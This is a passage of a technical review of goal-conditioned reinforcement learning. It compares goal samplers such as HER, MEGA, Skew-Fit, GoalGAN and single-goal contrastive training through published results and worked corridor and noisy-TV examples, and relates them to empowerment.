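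In the arm tasks, HER did better than some of the undirected samplers, which reverses the usual ranking. Diaz-Bone and colleagues attribute this to the open goal space, where an undirected agent can spend its time on positions unrelated to the target. MEGA has a similar problem with blocks on the floor.

MEGA is no longer the strongest sampler in these published tests. PEG beat it with a world model, DISCOVER beat it when there was a single known target, and SVGG beat it in point mazes and some arm tasks. The designers of the newer methods ran all the tests, and the tests did not all use the same base learner. DISCOVER's comparison also left out OMEGA, the version of MEGA designed for known targets. OMEGA does not use the target to choose a direction while its achieved goals are still far from it, so it would probably struggle in the six-dimensional maze too. It might have come closer to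 DISCOVER in the arm tasks, where HER did well by practising on the target from the start.

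## Training on a single fixed goal

In the MEGA study, the HER agent that pursued only distant goals solved none of the four tasks. *A Single Goal is All You Need* (Liu, Tang and Eysenbach, 2024) reports a learner for which this approach works well. The agent is given the same distant goal in every episode, yet it visits many states and learns to handle objects long before it first reaches the goal. It receives no rewards, demonstrations or easier goals, so the experiment is a useful test of whether wide coverage requires varied practice goals.

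### Contrastive goal-conditioned learning

Liu and colleagues used a learning method that Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. Contrastive learning trains a network to give matching inputs similar representations and mismatched inputs different ones. In this method, a state and action match the states that came after them.

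The method's value function, called the critic, contains two networks. One turns a state and action into a list of numbers, φ(s, a), and the other turns a possible future state into a list of the same length, ψ(s_f). The critic's score is their dot product, f(s, a, s_f) = φ(s, a) · ψ(s_f). Training repeats these steps:

1. The agent pursues a commanded goal, and the program stores the episode.
2. The program draws a transition from the replay buffer, along with a state that came later in the same episode. This later state is the positive example.
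3. It takes later states from other transitions as negative examples.
4. It trains the critic to pick out the positive example.
5. It trains the policy to choose actions that score highly for goals drawn from the buffer.

In the version that Liu and colleagues used, step 4 maximises

average of log [ exp f(s, a, s⁺) / Σ exp f(s, a, s_j) ]

where s⁺ is the positive example and the sum runs over all the candidates, including s⁺. A small penalty keeps the scores on a common scale. The ideal critic is then

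f(s, a, g) = log [ p(g | s, a) / p(g) ]

Here p(g | s, a) is the probability of finding the agent in g later, with distant times counting less, and p(g) is how common g is among later states overall. Suppose the kitchen makes up 5 percent of later states overall, but 20 percent after a left turn and 1 percent after a right turn. The left turn scores log(20/5), or about 1.4, and the right turn scores log(1/5), or about −1.6. A policy commanded to reach the kitchen therefore turns left. Dividing by p(g) doesn't affect this choice, because p(g) is the same for every action.

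Step 2 uses hindsight relabeling, taking as its positive example a goal the agent achieved later in the same episode, as in HER's "future" strategy. Step 5 also uses achieved goals, but they can come from other episodes. Relabeling is usually added to an existing reinforcement learning algorithm, but Eysenbach and colleagues show that it can serve as roughly the whole algorithm. The program never computes a reward, so nobody has to decide how close to the goal counts as success during training.

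The negative examples let the critic learn about many goals at once, which Matthews and colleagues describe as an efficient many-goals update. These examples should also prevent the bias that HER has when outcomes depend on chance, because the critic estimates how often a goal follows an action.

A different weakness of the critic's estimates is that they combine experience from every commanded goal, so they describe the agent's average behaviour rather than its behaviour when pursuing g. To prove that the policy improves, Eysenbach and colleagues had to discard examples in which the agent would have acted very differently if commanded to reach the goal it actually reached. This filter sometimes hurt performance, so they left it out of their main experiments.

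### One hard goal against a range of goals

Liu and colleagues changed only step 1, by always commanding the goal they would test the agent on. The proposed goals therefore have zero entropy. The training goals still vary, because they come from the states the agent has visited.

The experiments used three simulated Sawyer arm tasks and one maze task, with five training runs each. An episode counted as a success if the agent came close enough to the goal at any point. A random policy never succeeded on any task.

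| Task | Random episodes without a success | Average episodes before the single-goal agent's first success |
|---|---|---|
| Put a lid on a box | 600,000 | 3,197 |
| Move a block from one bin to another | 600,000 | 9,329 |
| Insert a peg into a hole | 600,000 | 15,895 |
| Move a point through a spiral maze | 400,000 | 11,724 |

The main comparison agent used the same learner but practised on easy, medium and hard goals chosen by people. The single-goal agent had a considerably higher success rate on all four tasks. This contrasts with the 2017 finding that HER learns faster with varied goals even when only one matters. But the comparison agent sampled evenly from a fixed list of goals, so it kept practising the easy ones. Liu and colleagues did not test samplers that adapt to the agent, such as MEGA or Skew-Fit, so their result doesn't show that training on one goal is better than training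 on a well-chosen sequence.

The choice of learner made a large difference. Liu and colleagues also commanded the single goal with SAC using sparse rewards, with and without HER, and with SAC using rewards designed for each task. All of these agents reached the goal rarely or never. RIS, a method that proposes intermediate goals about halfway to the final one, made progress only in the spiral maze. SAC with HER failed, so relabeling alone does not explain the exploration.

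The arm first learned to move its hand around, then to nudge the object, and then to pick it up. It also did things with no obvious connection to the goal, such as punching the lid so that it flipped over. To measure exploration, the researchers divided the object's possible horizontal positions into small cells and counted how many the object had visited. The count rose quickly, then levelled off once the agent was reaching the goal reliably.

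These results show that an agent can achieve broad coverage without a varied goal sampler. Skew-Fit's objective, the mutual information between goal and final state, can't explain this agent's exploration, because with only one goal it is zero whatever the agent does. The evidence on coverage is limited, though, because the count of visited cells can only rise and doesn't measure how evenly the agent visits them. Liu and colleagues also report this count only for the single-goal agent.

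Two further tests narrowed down the cause. Performance on the bin task fell when the policy trained only on the commanded goal instead of on goals from the buffer, so varied training goals still help when the proposed goals do not vary. Liu and colleagues also replaced the critic's dot product with one network that takes the state, action and goal together. With this critic, the single-goal agent did worse than the agent with a range of goals, according to the 2025 version of *A Single Goal is All You Need*. This suggests that the separate representations of states and goals matter, but the researchers could not say how these representations drive exploration.

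### How the critic can drive exploration

A follow-up study by Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, proposes an explanation. It starts from the assumption that training makes φ(s, a) equal to the average representation of the states that follow:

φ(s, a) = average of ψ(s_f) over later states

Taking the dot product of both sides with the goal's representation gives

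φ(s, a) · ψ(g) = average of ψ(s_f) · ψ(g) over later states

The left side is the score that the policy maximises, and the right side is the critic's measure of how similar the later states are to the goal. The policy therefore behaves as if it were rewarded for visiting states that resemble the goal, even if the agent has never reached the goal and the critic's estimate of how to get there is meaningless.

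Such a reward would trap the agent if the similarities stayed fixed, but they change during training. At the start, all states have nearly the same representation, so they all look similar to the goal. The part they share does not help distinguish positive examples from negative ones, so each update leaves it unchanged and lengthens the parts that differ. Bastankhah and colleagues then rescale every representation to length 1, which shrinks the shared part.

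Suppose a visited state's representation has a component of 0.8 along the goal's direction and 0.6 at right angles to it. An update lengthens the second component by half, to 0.9. Rescaling the representation to length 1 then gives components of 0.66 and 0.75. Repeating both steps gives 0.51 and 0.86. The state's similarity to the goal has fallen from 0.80 to 0.51 because the agent visited it without finding the goal.

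Suppose the goal is in room D, and the agent must pass through rooms A, B and C to reach it. All the rooms start with a similarity to the goal of 0.8. After many visits, room A's similarity has fallen to 0.51 while room B's is still near 0.8, so the policy favours actions that lead to B. Room B's similarity then falls too, and the agent moves on to C. This resembles frontier sampling, but the program doesn't estimate how rare any state is. Once the agent finds D, the goal becomes a positive example for the states on the way there. Their similarity to it rises, and the agent repeats the route.

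Bastankhah and colleagues prove that the similarity of visited states falls to zero if the goal's representation stays fixed and the other representations start out symmetrically around it. In their experiments, the route to the goal also becomes fully similar to it, but they do not prove that this always happens. The proof depends on the rescaling, which Liu and colleagues' original agent did not use, so it doesn't fully explain the original results. However, the penalty on the original critic's scores might have had a similar effect.

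### Testing the explanation

In the most direct tests, Bastankhah and colleagues changed the representations of parts of a four-room maze and observed where the agent went. When they gave a patch of one room the same representation as the goal, the agent visited that room much more often, and it often detoured through the patch even in episodes where it reached the real goal. When they instead gave a whole room the opposite of the goal's representation, the agent avoided it and found another route. These results are strong evidence that similarity to the goal guides the agent's behaviour.

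The researchers also built a simplified version without neural networks, which stores 16 numbers for each state and is given the state that each action leads to. They tested it on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs. Before the first success, states that the agent had visited more often became less similar to the goal, and afterwards they became more similar. When the researchers replaced the 16 numbers with a separate similarity value for each pair of states, the agent needed about 100 times as much experience and ended with a low success rate. Exploration therefore seems to depend on compact representations that relate the states to one another, and it doesn't require a neural network.

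Another test compared the single goal with a random goal direction drawn for each episode. In a four-room maze, some patches started out dissimilar to the goal. The single-goal agent avoided them, and the other states' similarity to the goal fell towards zero. The random-goal agent visited the patches. These visits kept the older rooms from becoming dissimilar to the goal, and the agent often got stuck in small areas that remained slightly more similar to the goal than the rest. This may help explain why a range of goals did worse in the earlier experiments. But random directions are a crude way to propose goals, and many may not correspond to any real state.

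### Coverage shaped by the goal

The explanation implies that the agent covers states selectively, because states that never resemble the goal don't attract it. Bastankhah and colleagues measured coverage in a continuous four-room maze, comparing the single-goal agent with a PPO agent that received a reward for reaching the goal and a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. The table gives the share of cells each agent visited in 300,000 steps, averaged over at least five runs.

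| Version of the maze | Number of cells | Single-goal agent | Agent with novelty bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 121 | 90% | 82% |
| One room has an extra coordinate that changes at random | 371 | 36% | 91% |
| The agent can also move along an irrelevant third dimension | 1,331 | 40% | 65% |

In the plain maze, the single-goal agent covered slightly more than the agent rewarded for exploring. In the other two versions it covered much less, which Bastankhah and colleagues count as an advantage because the extra states do not help the agent reach the goal. For a designer who wants even coverage, the lower coverage would be a weakness. In the version with an irrelevant dimension, the single-goal agent still explored that dimension. It visited about 530 cells, and the plane containing the start and goal has only 121, so at least three-quarters of the cells it visited were outside that plane.

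The results for unreachable goals conflict. Liu and colleagues gave an agent an impossible goal in a maze, and it appeared to head towards the goal, got stuck and explored few states. In Bastankhah and colleagues' simplified version, an agent with an unreachable goal eventually covered the whole maze and then wandered at random. The results possibly differ because the simplified version keeps the goal's representation fixed. In a neural network, updates to nearby states can also change the goal's representation, so the states closest to an impossible goal may keep resembling it. So a designer with no particular goal in mind can't rely on an arbitrary one to produce wide coverage.

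### Evidence from other tasks

*Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to teams of agents in simplified battles from the game StarCraft. Every episode had the same goal of reducing the enemies' total health to zero. Over five runs per setting, the method won about three times as often as the better of two standard methods in one battle. In four others, it was the only one of the three to win. In one of these battles, the agents had tried several strategies by 2 million steps, before their first win. They first fled from the enemy and later learned to stand still and shoot.

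The comparison methods received a reward only for winning. The contrastive method also trained on the health totals the team had achieved, so it could learn which actions damaged the enemy even in battles the team lost. Part of its advantage may therefore come from the choice of goal space. Nimonkar and colleagues report that the method is not overly sensitive to this choice, but they acknowledge that some tasks are hard to express as goals. They also tested simulated robots, but those agents practised on goals spread over a disc, so the results provide little evidence about single-goal training.

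Benjamin Eysenbach co-authored all the single-goal studies described here, so they are not independent replications. They also measure success only on the commanded goals. Step 5 trains the policy on many goals, so the agent may be able to reach other places on command, but a high success rate on one goal doesn't show that it can.

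## How the samplers differ in strength and direction

A single practice goal can lead an agent through most of a maze, so the variety of proposed goals is a poor guide to coverage. Coverage depends more on the sampler's strength (how quickly it evens out the agent's visits) and direction (which states it steers the agent towards).

### A corridor with five cells

Suppose an agent starts at one end of a five-cell corridor and has already ended many episodes there. We calculated the results of this hypothetical example for this report.

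| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of past visits | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Success rate when it is the goal | 1 | 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.05 |

The entropy of the past visits is 1.26 nats. A nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms, equal to 1.44 bits. Evenly spread visits would give the maximum entropy, 1.61 nats.

Four samplers would treat cell 5 very differently:

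- A RIG-like sampler copies past visits, so it proposes cell 5 in 2 percent of episodes.
- Skew-Fit with α = −1 proposes every cell equally often, so cell 5 gets 20 percent.
- MEGA draws 100 candidates from past visits and picks the rarest. Without its filter for hard goals, it proposes cell 5 whenever at least one candidate comes from there. The probability of that is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 percent. Otherwise it nearly always proposes cell 4.
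- GoalGAN accepts only goals with success rates between 10 and 90 percent. It proposes cells 3 and 4, here equally often, and never cell 5.

Suppose the agent reaches every goal and collects new episodes until they make up 10 percent of all the data, while each sampler's proposals stay fixed. The results are then as follows.

| Sampler | Entropy of the proposed goals | Entropy of all visits afterwards |
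|---|---|---|
| RIG-like | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Skew-Fit, α = −1 | 1.61 | 1.33 |
| GoalGAN | 0.69 | 1.34 |
| MEGA, no filter | 0.39 | 1.41 |

MEGA's proposals are the least varied, but they raise coverage the most. Another visit to a cell raises the entropy of the visit distribution if −log of the cell's share of visits is above the current entropy, and lowers it otherwise. The current entropy is 1.26, so a visit to cell 1, where −log of the share is 0.69, lowers it, and a visit to cell 5, where the value is 3.91, raises it. Skew-Fit spends a fifth of its episodes on cell 1, while MEGA spends almost all of its episodes where a visit raises the entropy most.

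MEGA's goals vary over time. After this round, cell 5 has about 10 percent of all visits and cell 4 about 9 percent, so MEGA would switch to cell 4.

### When the agent misses its goals

With the success rates in the example, the agent would fail in about 90 percent of the episodes where MEGA proposes the goal. The entropy of all visits then depends on where the failed attempts end. They might end wherever past episodes did, as when an arm fumbles an object and leaves it in a familiar place. Or they might stop one cell short of the goal, as when a robot walks most of the way. The next table gives the entropy in each case and includes a version of MEGA whose filter removes cell 5.

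| Sampler | Every goal reached | Failures end where past episodes did | Failures stop one cell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIG-like | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.25 |
| Skew-Fit, α = −1 | 1.33 | 1.27 | 1.30 |
| GoalGAN | 1.34 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| MEGA, no filter | 1.41 | 1.28 | 1.35 |
| MEGA, cell 5 filtered out | 1.34 | 1.30 | 1.33 |

If failed episodes end in familiar places, GoalGAN overtakes unfiltered MEGA because it does not use episodes on cell 5, which the agent reaches only 5 percent of the time. MEGA would match GoalGAN if the agent reached cell 5 about 18 percent of the time. Adding the filter to MEGA also closes the gap.

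If failed attempts stop one cell short of the goal, MEGA stays ahead and the filter makes it slightly worse, because most attempts at cell 5 end in cell 4, which is also rare. An unreachable goal can therefore be a good choice if the attempt takes the agent somewhere useful, which is the idea behind PEG's scoring rule.

Entropy over the five known cells also doesn't measure discovery. If the corridor has a sixth cell that the agent has never seen, the agent can find it only from cell 5, at the far end. When failures end in familiar places, about 6 in 100 new episodes end in cell 5 under unfiltered MEGA, compared with about 1 in 100 under GoalGAN. MEGA would therefore be more likely to find the sixth cell, even though GoalGAN evens out the known cells faster. GoalGAN would start proposing cell 5 only after practice on nearer cells had raised the agent's success rate at reaching cell 5 above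 10 percent.

### One setting for strength

The density-based samplers form a single family, with Skew-Fit's exponent α as the setting. If p is a state's share of past visits and the density estimate is exact, its share of the proposals is proportional to

p · p^α = p^(1 + α)

In the corridor, α changes the proposals as follows.

| α | Share of proposals for cell 5 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | Copies past visits, like RIG |
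| −0.5 | 7% | Partly evens them out |
| −1 | 20% | Proposes every reached cell equally often |
| −2.5 | 83% | Mostly proposes the rarest cell |
| Towards minus infinity | Towards 100% | Always proposes the rarest cell, like MEGA with unlimited candidates |

The setting of −2.5 that Pong and colleagues used for their ant labyrinth would behave much like MEGA here. Comparing Skew-Fit with MEGA is therefore partly comparing two strengths of the same rule.

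The number of candidates controls MEGA's strength in a similar way. With one candidate, MEGA proposes goals in proportion to past visits. With 10, it proposes cell 5 in 18 percent of episodes and cell 4 in 47 percent, a pattern that no value of α would produce. With 100, it proposes cell 5 in 87 percent of episodes.

HER, GoalGAN and single-goal training are outside this family because their proposals don't depend directly on how often the agent has visited a state, so changing α can't turn one of them into another.

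### How the goal space sets the direction

Whether a state counts as rare depends on how the goal space is divided, so every sampler that favours rare states shares MEGA's dependence on the designer's coordinates. Suppose a designer splits cell 1 of the corridor into 50 smaller cells that each hold 1 percent of past visits. Cell 5 still holds 2 percent, so it is no longer the rarest.

Although the corridor itself hasn't changed, Skew-Fit with α = −1 would now spread its goals over 54 cells and put 93 percent of its goals in the old cell 1, up from 20 percent. MEGA would send the agent there almost every time. The RIG-like sampler would still propose the old cell 1 half of the time, because copying past visits gives the same result in any coordinates.

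Stretching a whole axis by the same factor can change which goals the sampler proposes, because practical density estimates count visits within a fixed distance. Suppose a program counts the past visits within 1 unit of a goal, and a designer changes one axis from centimetres to millimetres. The program used to count a visit 5 mm from the goal along that axis, but now it does not. Goals spread along the stretched axis therefore look rarer than before, and the sampler proposes more of them. If densities were exact, stretching the axis would do no harm, because every density would fall by the same proportion and the rarest goal would stay the rarest.

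Yang and colleagues reduce this problem by rescaling every feature to a standard range of variation before they count neighbours. This removes the effect of the units, but it doesn't help if one region is described in finer detail than another or if the goal includes irrelevant features.

The choice of features often has the largest effect. *TLDR* (2024) points out that a robot arm might seek out joint positions it has rarely visited when it could learn more by interacting with objects. Suppose the arm has seven joints with ten distinguishable positions each, and an object can be in any of 100 places on a table. Visiting all 10 million postures evenly gives an entropy of 16.1 nats, while moving the object can add at most 4.6. If goals are complete states, a sampler that favours rare goals can keep the arm changing posture for a very long time without touching the object. If goals specify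 only the object's position, as in the robot-arm tasks used to test HER and MEGA, the agent can reach a new goal only by moving the object.

*TLDR* tries to reduce the dependence on coordinates by learning a representation of states in which distance reflects the number of steps between them. It then favours candidate goals that are far from their nearest neighbours in this representation. Recording positions in millimetres instead of centimetres does not change the number of steps between two states. However, the method still does not measure whether a distant state is worth reaching.

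### Variables the agent cannot control

A goal space may include things the agent can observe but not influence. The standard example is the "noisy TV", a screen that shows random pictures. A sampler that favours rare goals will keep proposing these pictures because each one is unusual.

Suppose one room in a four-room building has a TV that shows one of 16 pictures at random. A goal specifies a room and, for the TV room, also a picture. The policy always reaches the commanded room but can't affect the picture.

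| Setting | Entropy of the goals | Mutual information between goal and final state |
|---|---|---|
| No TV, each room proposed equally often | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| TV, each room proposed equally often | 3 bits | 2 bits |
| TV, each of the 19 goals proposed equally often | 4.25 bits | 0.88 bits |

Adding the TV raises H(G), the entropy of the goals, by 1 bit without adding any mutual information. Sampling the 19 goals uniformly raises H(G) further but puts 84 percent of goals in the TV room, so the commanded goal determines less about where the agent ends up.

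In Skew-Fit's full objective, H(G) − H(G | S), the TV adds the same uncertainty to both terms, so it cancels. But the goal sampler maximises only H(G) and leaves the second term to the policy, which can't make the TV's random picture predictable. MEGA divides the work in a similar way. Pitis and colleagues relate it to empowerment, with the sampler raising the entropy of achieved goals and relabeled training making the results of each command more predictable. That training can't make a random picture predictable either.

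When the TV can show many pictures, more practice doesn't solve the problem, because each trip to the TV adds new pictures to the buffer and these become the next rare goals. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) distinguishes a TV that is already on from one the agent can switch on, perhaps by accident. The second kind can be harder to recognise as noise, because the agent controls whether the pictures appear but not which one it sees.

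GoalGAN would reject picture goals from a TV that can show 50,000 pictures, because the agent almost never matches the right one. With four pictures, the agent succeeds 25 percent of the time by luck, so these goals stay within GoalGAN's difficulty band, as do the goals beyond the slippery ramp.

Pitis and colleagues say that MEGA avoids the noisy-TV problem because it uses a small, meaningful goal space. This is true if the designer leaves the TV out of the goal space, but it doesn't show that MEGA's selection rule would work if the TV were included. The filter might remove some of the TV goals if the Q-function had learned that they were hard to reach.

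### Experiments on control and noise

Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, measure control directly by estimating empowerment from recorded experience alone. They train a policy with 50 numbered skills and estimate how much knowing the skill number helps predict the states that follow. Empowerment is defined as the maximum of this quantity, and the policy approaches it by learning to make the results of its skills as distinct as possible.

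In a maze with random teleporters, the estimate collapsed at the teleporter entrances, where the agent can't control what happens next. In an ordinary maze, it peaked at the corridor junctions and fell in dead ends. In a task with a four-legged robot and a ball, it peaked near the ball and dropped sharply when the robot kicked the ball away. A density-based sampler would miss these differences, since a dead end can be as rare as a junction. Garg and colleagues could only check whether these maps looked sensible, because they had no way to compute the true values.

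In another experiment, a goal-reaching agent received a bonus for passing through states with high empowerment, with five runs per setting. It learned faster than the same agent without the bonus on five combinations of task and dataset, including one with teleporters, and performed about as well on the others. The bonus changed the policy's objective rather than the choice of goals, so the experiment does not show whether empowerment would make a better goal sampler.

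SUN's score uses reachability, which is easier to estimate than control. Yang and colleagues tested the contribution of reachability by selecting goals by novelty alone, which is close to MEGA's rule without the filter. In two gridworlds with 20 runs each, the novelty-only agent kept choosing unreachable goals throughout training. Including reachability in the score cut the average rate of these choices about eightfold. Novelty alone was enough in a task where the agent could reach every goal.

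But a reachable goal may be outside the agent's control. If a TV switches at random among 16 pictures at every step, the agent can wait in front of it until the goal picture appears. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value of that goal to an agent already in front of the TV would be about 0.86, close to the maximum of 1. With 50,000 pictures it would be about 0.002, low enough to make the goal unattractive. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that their visit counts stop working for images, because almost every image is unique, so almost every goal looks equally new.

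Single-goal training avoids part of the problem because it does not favour rare states. In the four-room maze where one room had a random extra coordinate, Bastankhah and colleagues found that the agent with a novelty bonus spent roughly two to four times as much of each episode in the noisy room as the single-goal agent, even after it had found the goal. However, the noise reduced the two agents' success by similar amounts, about 8 percent for the single-goal agent and 11 percent for the agent with the bonus.

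*Dual Goal Representations* (2025) introduces another approach, a goal representation that in theory keeps everything an optimal policy needs and ignores noise unrelated to the agent's actions. A density estimate based on this representation should not count a new TV picture as a new goal. The experiments used fixed datasets, so they did not test this effect on exploration.

Control can't simply replace novelty, either. In *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025), agents driven by novelty did well in deterministic environments, while empowerment was more effective in environments with random changes. But an agent driven by empowerment alone explored poorly because it wasn't rewarded for visiting unfamiliar places, and in one test it could not get past a bottleneck to the rest of the environment.

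*Exploring the Edges of Latent State Clusters for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that MEGA lacks a systematic way to exclude goals the agent can't achieve, which can make its exploration inefficient. This criticism applies most clearly to the version in the paper's comparison, which used a learned world model. The original MEGA filtered goals by Q-value, though imperfectly.

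In *GRIMGEP*, Kovač, Laversanne-Finot and Oudeyer (2020) built a simulated three-room environment for the oldest and most direct test of a goal sampler with a noisy TV. The agent sees the rooms through a camera, and one of its actions switches the TV on or off. When on, the TV shows a random photograph from a set of 50,000, with a 10 percent chance of changing it at each step. The test goals showed the other objects in the rooms, and the score measured how well the objects in the agent's final view matched those in the goal, with 1 as a perfect match.

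They tested Skew-Fit and a sampler that counts coarse versions of past images and favours the rarest. They also combined each sampler with their own method, which groups similar images and favours groups where the agent's performance is changing. The sampler then picks a goal from the chosen group. The results come from 15 runs per method.

| Sampler | TV goals, sampler alone | Score, sampler alone | TV goals, with learning progress | Score, with learning progress |
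|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count-based | 80% | 0.15 | 10% | 0.48 |
| Skew-Fit, α = −0.25 | 45% | 0.33 | 10% | 0.52 |
| Skew-Fit, α = −0.75 | 23% | 0.37 | 15% | 0.54 |

When they did not measure learning progress, all three samplers proposed many pictures that the agent could not reproduce. Performance also declined during training as the agent forgot goals it had learned. Measuring learning progress helped because the agent's performance on TV goals stayed poor however much it practised.

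The milder version of Skew-Fit proposed more TV goals than the stronger one, the opposite of what the corridor example would suggest. This may reflect chance, since results for the milder version varied widely between runs. It could also be because Skew-Fit uses its weights to train the image model. Stronger weights make the model train on more TV pictures, so it may learn to represent them better and no longer score them as rare. The stronger version eventually proposed fewer TV goals, but its early practice on them still hurt its final performance.

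A further test with the count-based sampler separated the effect of grouping goals from the effect of measuring progress. When the program chose groups at random, the agent no longer practised too many TV goals, but it still practised too many near its starting point. Measuring progress moved it on to the other rooms. The grouping relied on an existing object-recognition network, which limits the method to realistic scenes.

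In an earlier two-dimensional version of the test, Kovač and colleagues included a sampler like RIG that chose goals according to how often they had been visited. It performed poorly because most of its goals were in the starting room. With Skew-Fit, the agent left the starting room but was strongly drawn to the TV. Making a density-based sampler stronger can therefore get an agent away from the start, but it does not help the agent distinguish a useful object from a source of noise.

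### The methods side by side

The table describes each method as its designers used it. With an off-policy learner, a designer could combine most of these rules for proposing goals with a different relabeling rule. The implied objective is what the whole procedure tends to increase, and it may differ from the stated objective.

| Method | Proposed goals | Training goals | Implied objective | Typical failure |
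|---|---|---|---|---|
| HER | Goals from the environment, usually the desired ones | Mostly states reached later in the same episode, plus some original goals | Success at the supplied goals, with most practice on states the agent already reaches | No progress when the supplied goals are far from anything the agent has reached |
| RIG | Samples from a model of past images | Half from the model, half mostly later states | Success at commonly visited states | Goals stay close to the start |
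| GoalGAN | Goals the agent reaches sometimes but not always | The same goals, without relabeling | Average goal success | Continued practice on goals where success depends on chance |
| Skew-Fit | Past states, weighted towards rare ones | Half from the same weighted distribution, half mostly later states | Evenly spread goals | Rare goals that the agent cannot reach or control |
| MEGA | The rarest of a set of past achieved goals | A mix of later states and past achieved, proposed and, where known, desired goals | Entropy of all goals achieved so far | Rare accidents that the agent cannot repeat |
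| OMEGA | MEGA's goals at first, then the desired goals | The same mix as MEGA | Coverage first, then success at the desired goals | Wasted exploration when the desired goals are distant and the goal space is large |
| Single-goal training | The same distant goal in every episode | Later states for the critic, and past states from any episode for the policy | Visits to states whose learned representation resembles the goal's | Getting stuck on the way to an impossible goal, as Liu and colleagues observed |

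## Whether the trained policy inherits a drive for coverage or control

The objectives in the table above belong to whole training procedures, but a designer usually keeps only the policy after training. If the policy still tends to visit many states or keep many outcomes within reach, it must have learned to do so from its own reward.

### Empowerment and goal-reaching

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 as a measure of how much an agent can influence its surroundings. They treated the environment as a communication channel, with the agent's actions as input and later states as output. The capacity of a channel is the largest mutual information that any choice of inputs allows. For a single step from state s, empowerment is

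E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

where A is the action, S′ is the next state and p(a) is a distribution over actions. If each action has a certain result, E(s) is the logarithm of the number of different results. At a crossroads where four actions lead to four places, it is 2 bits. In a dead end where three of the four actions run into a wall, only two results are possible, so it is 1 bit. If a random wind decides where the agent goes, it is 0.

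For goal-reaching agents, Pitis and colleagues define empowerment as the capacity of the channel from the commanded goal, rather than from actions, to the achieved goal. This version depends on the policy as well as the environment, so a policy that ignores its commands has no empowerment, even in a state from which many goals are reachable.

Ordinary goal-reaching training tends to raise this capacity. *Variational Empowerment as Representation Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) starts from the same bound on mutual information as Skew-Fit, which uses a distribution q(g | s) to guess the goal from the state. If this distribution is a bell curve of fixed width centred on the state, the policy's objective becomes the negative squared distance to the goal, up to constants. Standard goal-reaching therefore maximises a lower bound on the mutual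 information between goals and states. Choi and colleagues call the bound very loose because the distribution never adapts to the agent. But a fixed distribution keeps the reward function constant during training, which makes learning more stable.

Success rates give a firmer guarantee. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, imagine an observer who watches a trajectory and guesses which goal the agent was pursuing. If no trajectory can satisfy two goals, the observer can guess the goal that the agent satisfied, and will be right at least as often as the agent succeeds. Suppose there are N equally likely goals and the average success rate is c, with c at least 1/N. Fano's inequality, a standard result that links error rates to information, then gives

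I(G; trajectory) ≥ log N − h(c) − (1 − c) log(N − 1)

where h(c) is the entropy of an event with probability c. With four goals and 90 percent success, the mutual information is at least 1.37 of a possible 2 bits. With 100 goals and the same success rate, it is at least 5.5 of a possible 6.6 bits. A sampler that finds new goals raises N, and a policy that learns to reach them raises c, so together they raise the minimum. Empowerment is at least as large as this mutual information. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues wrote about a person with an AI assistant, but the inequality applies to any policy that takes a goal as input.

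Relabeling can also make commands more effective when the goals are learned skills. Choi and colleagues added a form of HER to DIAYN, which trains a policy to perform numbered skills and a classifier to identify the skill from the resulting state. With 1,000 skills on a simulated humanoid, the classifier's accuracy rose from 10 to 76 percent. On a simulated ant, it rose only from 0.5 to 3 percent.

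### On-policy and off-policy maximisation

Pitis and colleagues distinguish two ways of maximising empowerment. On-policy methods, in which they include DISCERN, RIG and Skew-Fit, try to raise the mutual information between the goals the agent pursues and the goals it achieves. These methods need varied practice goals, because the mutual information can't exceed the entropy of those goals.

MEGA is off-policy. Because its agent relabels experience, the proposed goals don't have to come from the distribution that would maximise empowerment, as long as pursuing them produces useful data. The procedure as a whole tends to increase

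H(past achieved goals) − H(achieved goal | commanded goal)

The sampler raises the first term, and relabeled training lowers the second.

Pitis and colleagues give two reasons why this only approximates empowerment. First, MEGA chooses which goals to propose by maximising the expression, whereas the definition of empowerment takes the maximum over the commands whose results it measures. Second, the first term covers everything in the buffer, including the results of old policies, whereas the definition concerns the current policy.

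Suppose MEGA has sent the agent in the four-room building to room D in every recent episode. The on-policy mutual information is zero because the agent receives only one command. But if the policy can reach all four rooms when told to, its empowerment is 2 bits.

Now suppose the buffer holds 1,000 visits to each room, but the policy can no longer reach C or D and goes to A when given either goal. The past achieved goals have 2 bits of entropy, and the command fully predicts the result, so the expression gives 2 bits. The current policy can produce only two outcomes, so its true empowerment is 1 bit.

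### What the policy's reward leaves out

The policy's own objective is simpler than the objective of the whole procedure. In an ordinary episodic task, training adjusts the policy π to maximise

J(π) = Σ p(g) · V(s₀, g)

where p(g) is the share of training devoted to goal g, and V(s₀, g) is the expected total reward for pursuing g from the starting state. The sampler affects p(g), but V(s₀, g) contains no term for coverage. If the policy can treat each goal separately, the best way to reach room A is the same whether MEGA, GoalGAN or a person chose the practice goals.

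A policy can also have high empowerment without seeking it. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that empowerment in the original sense belongs to a state and its dynamics, so a policy cannot change it directly. Training can make a policy use more of the available capacity or move to states where the capacity is high. Goal-reaching training does the first by making commands produce distinct results. It rewards moving to high-capacity states only if doing so helps with the current goal.

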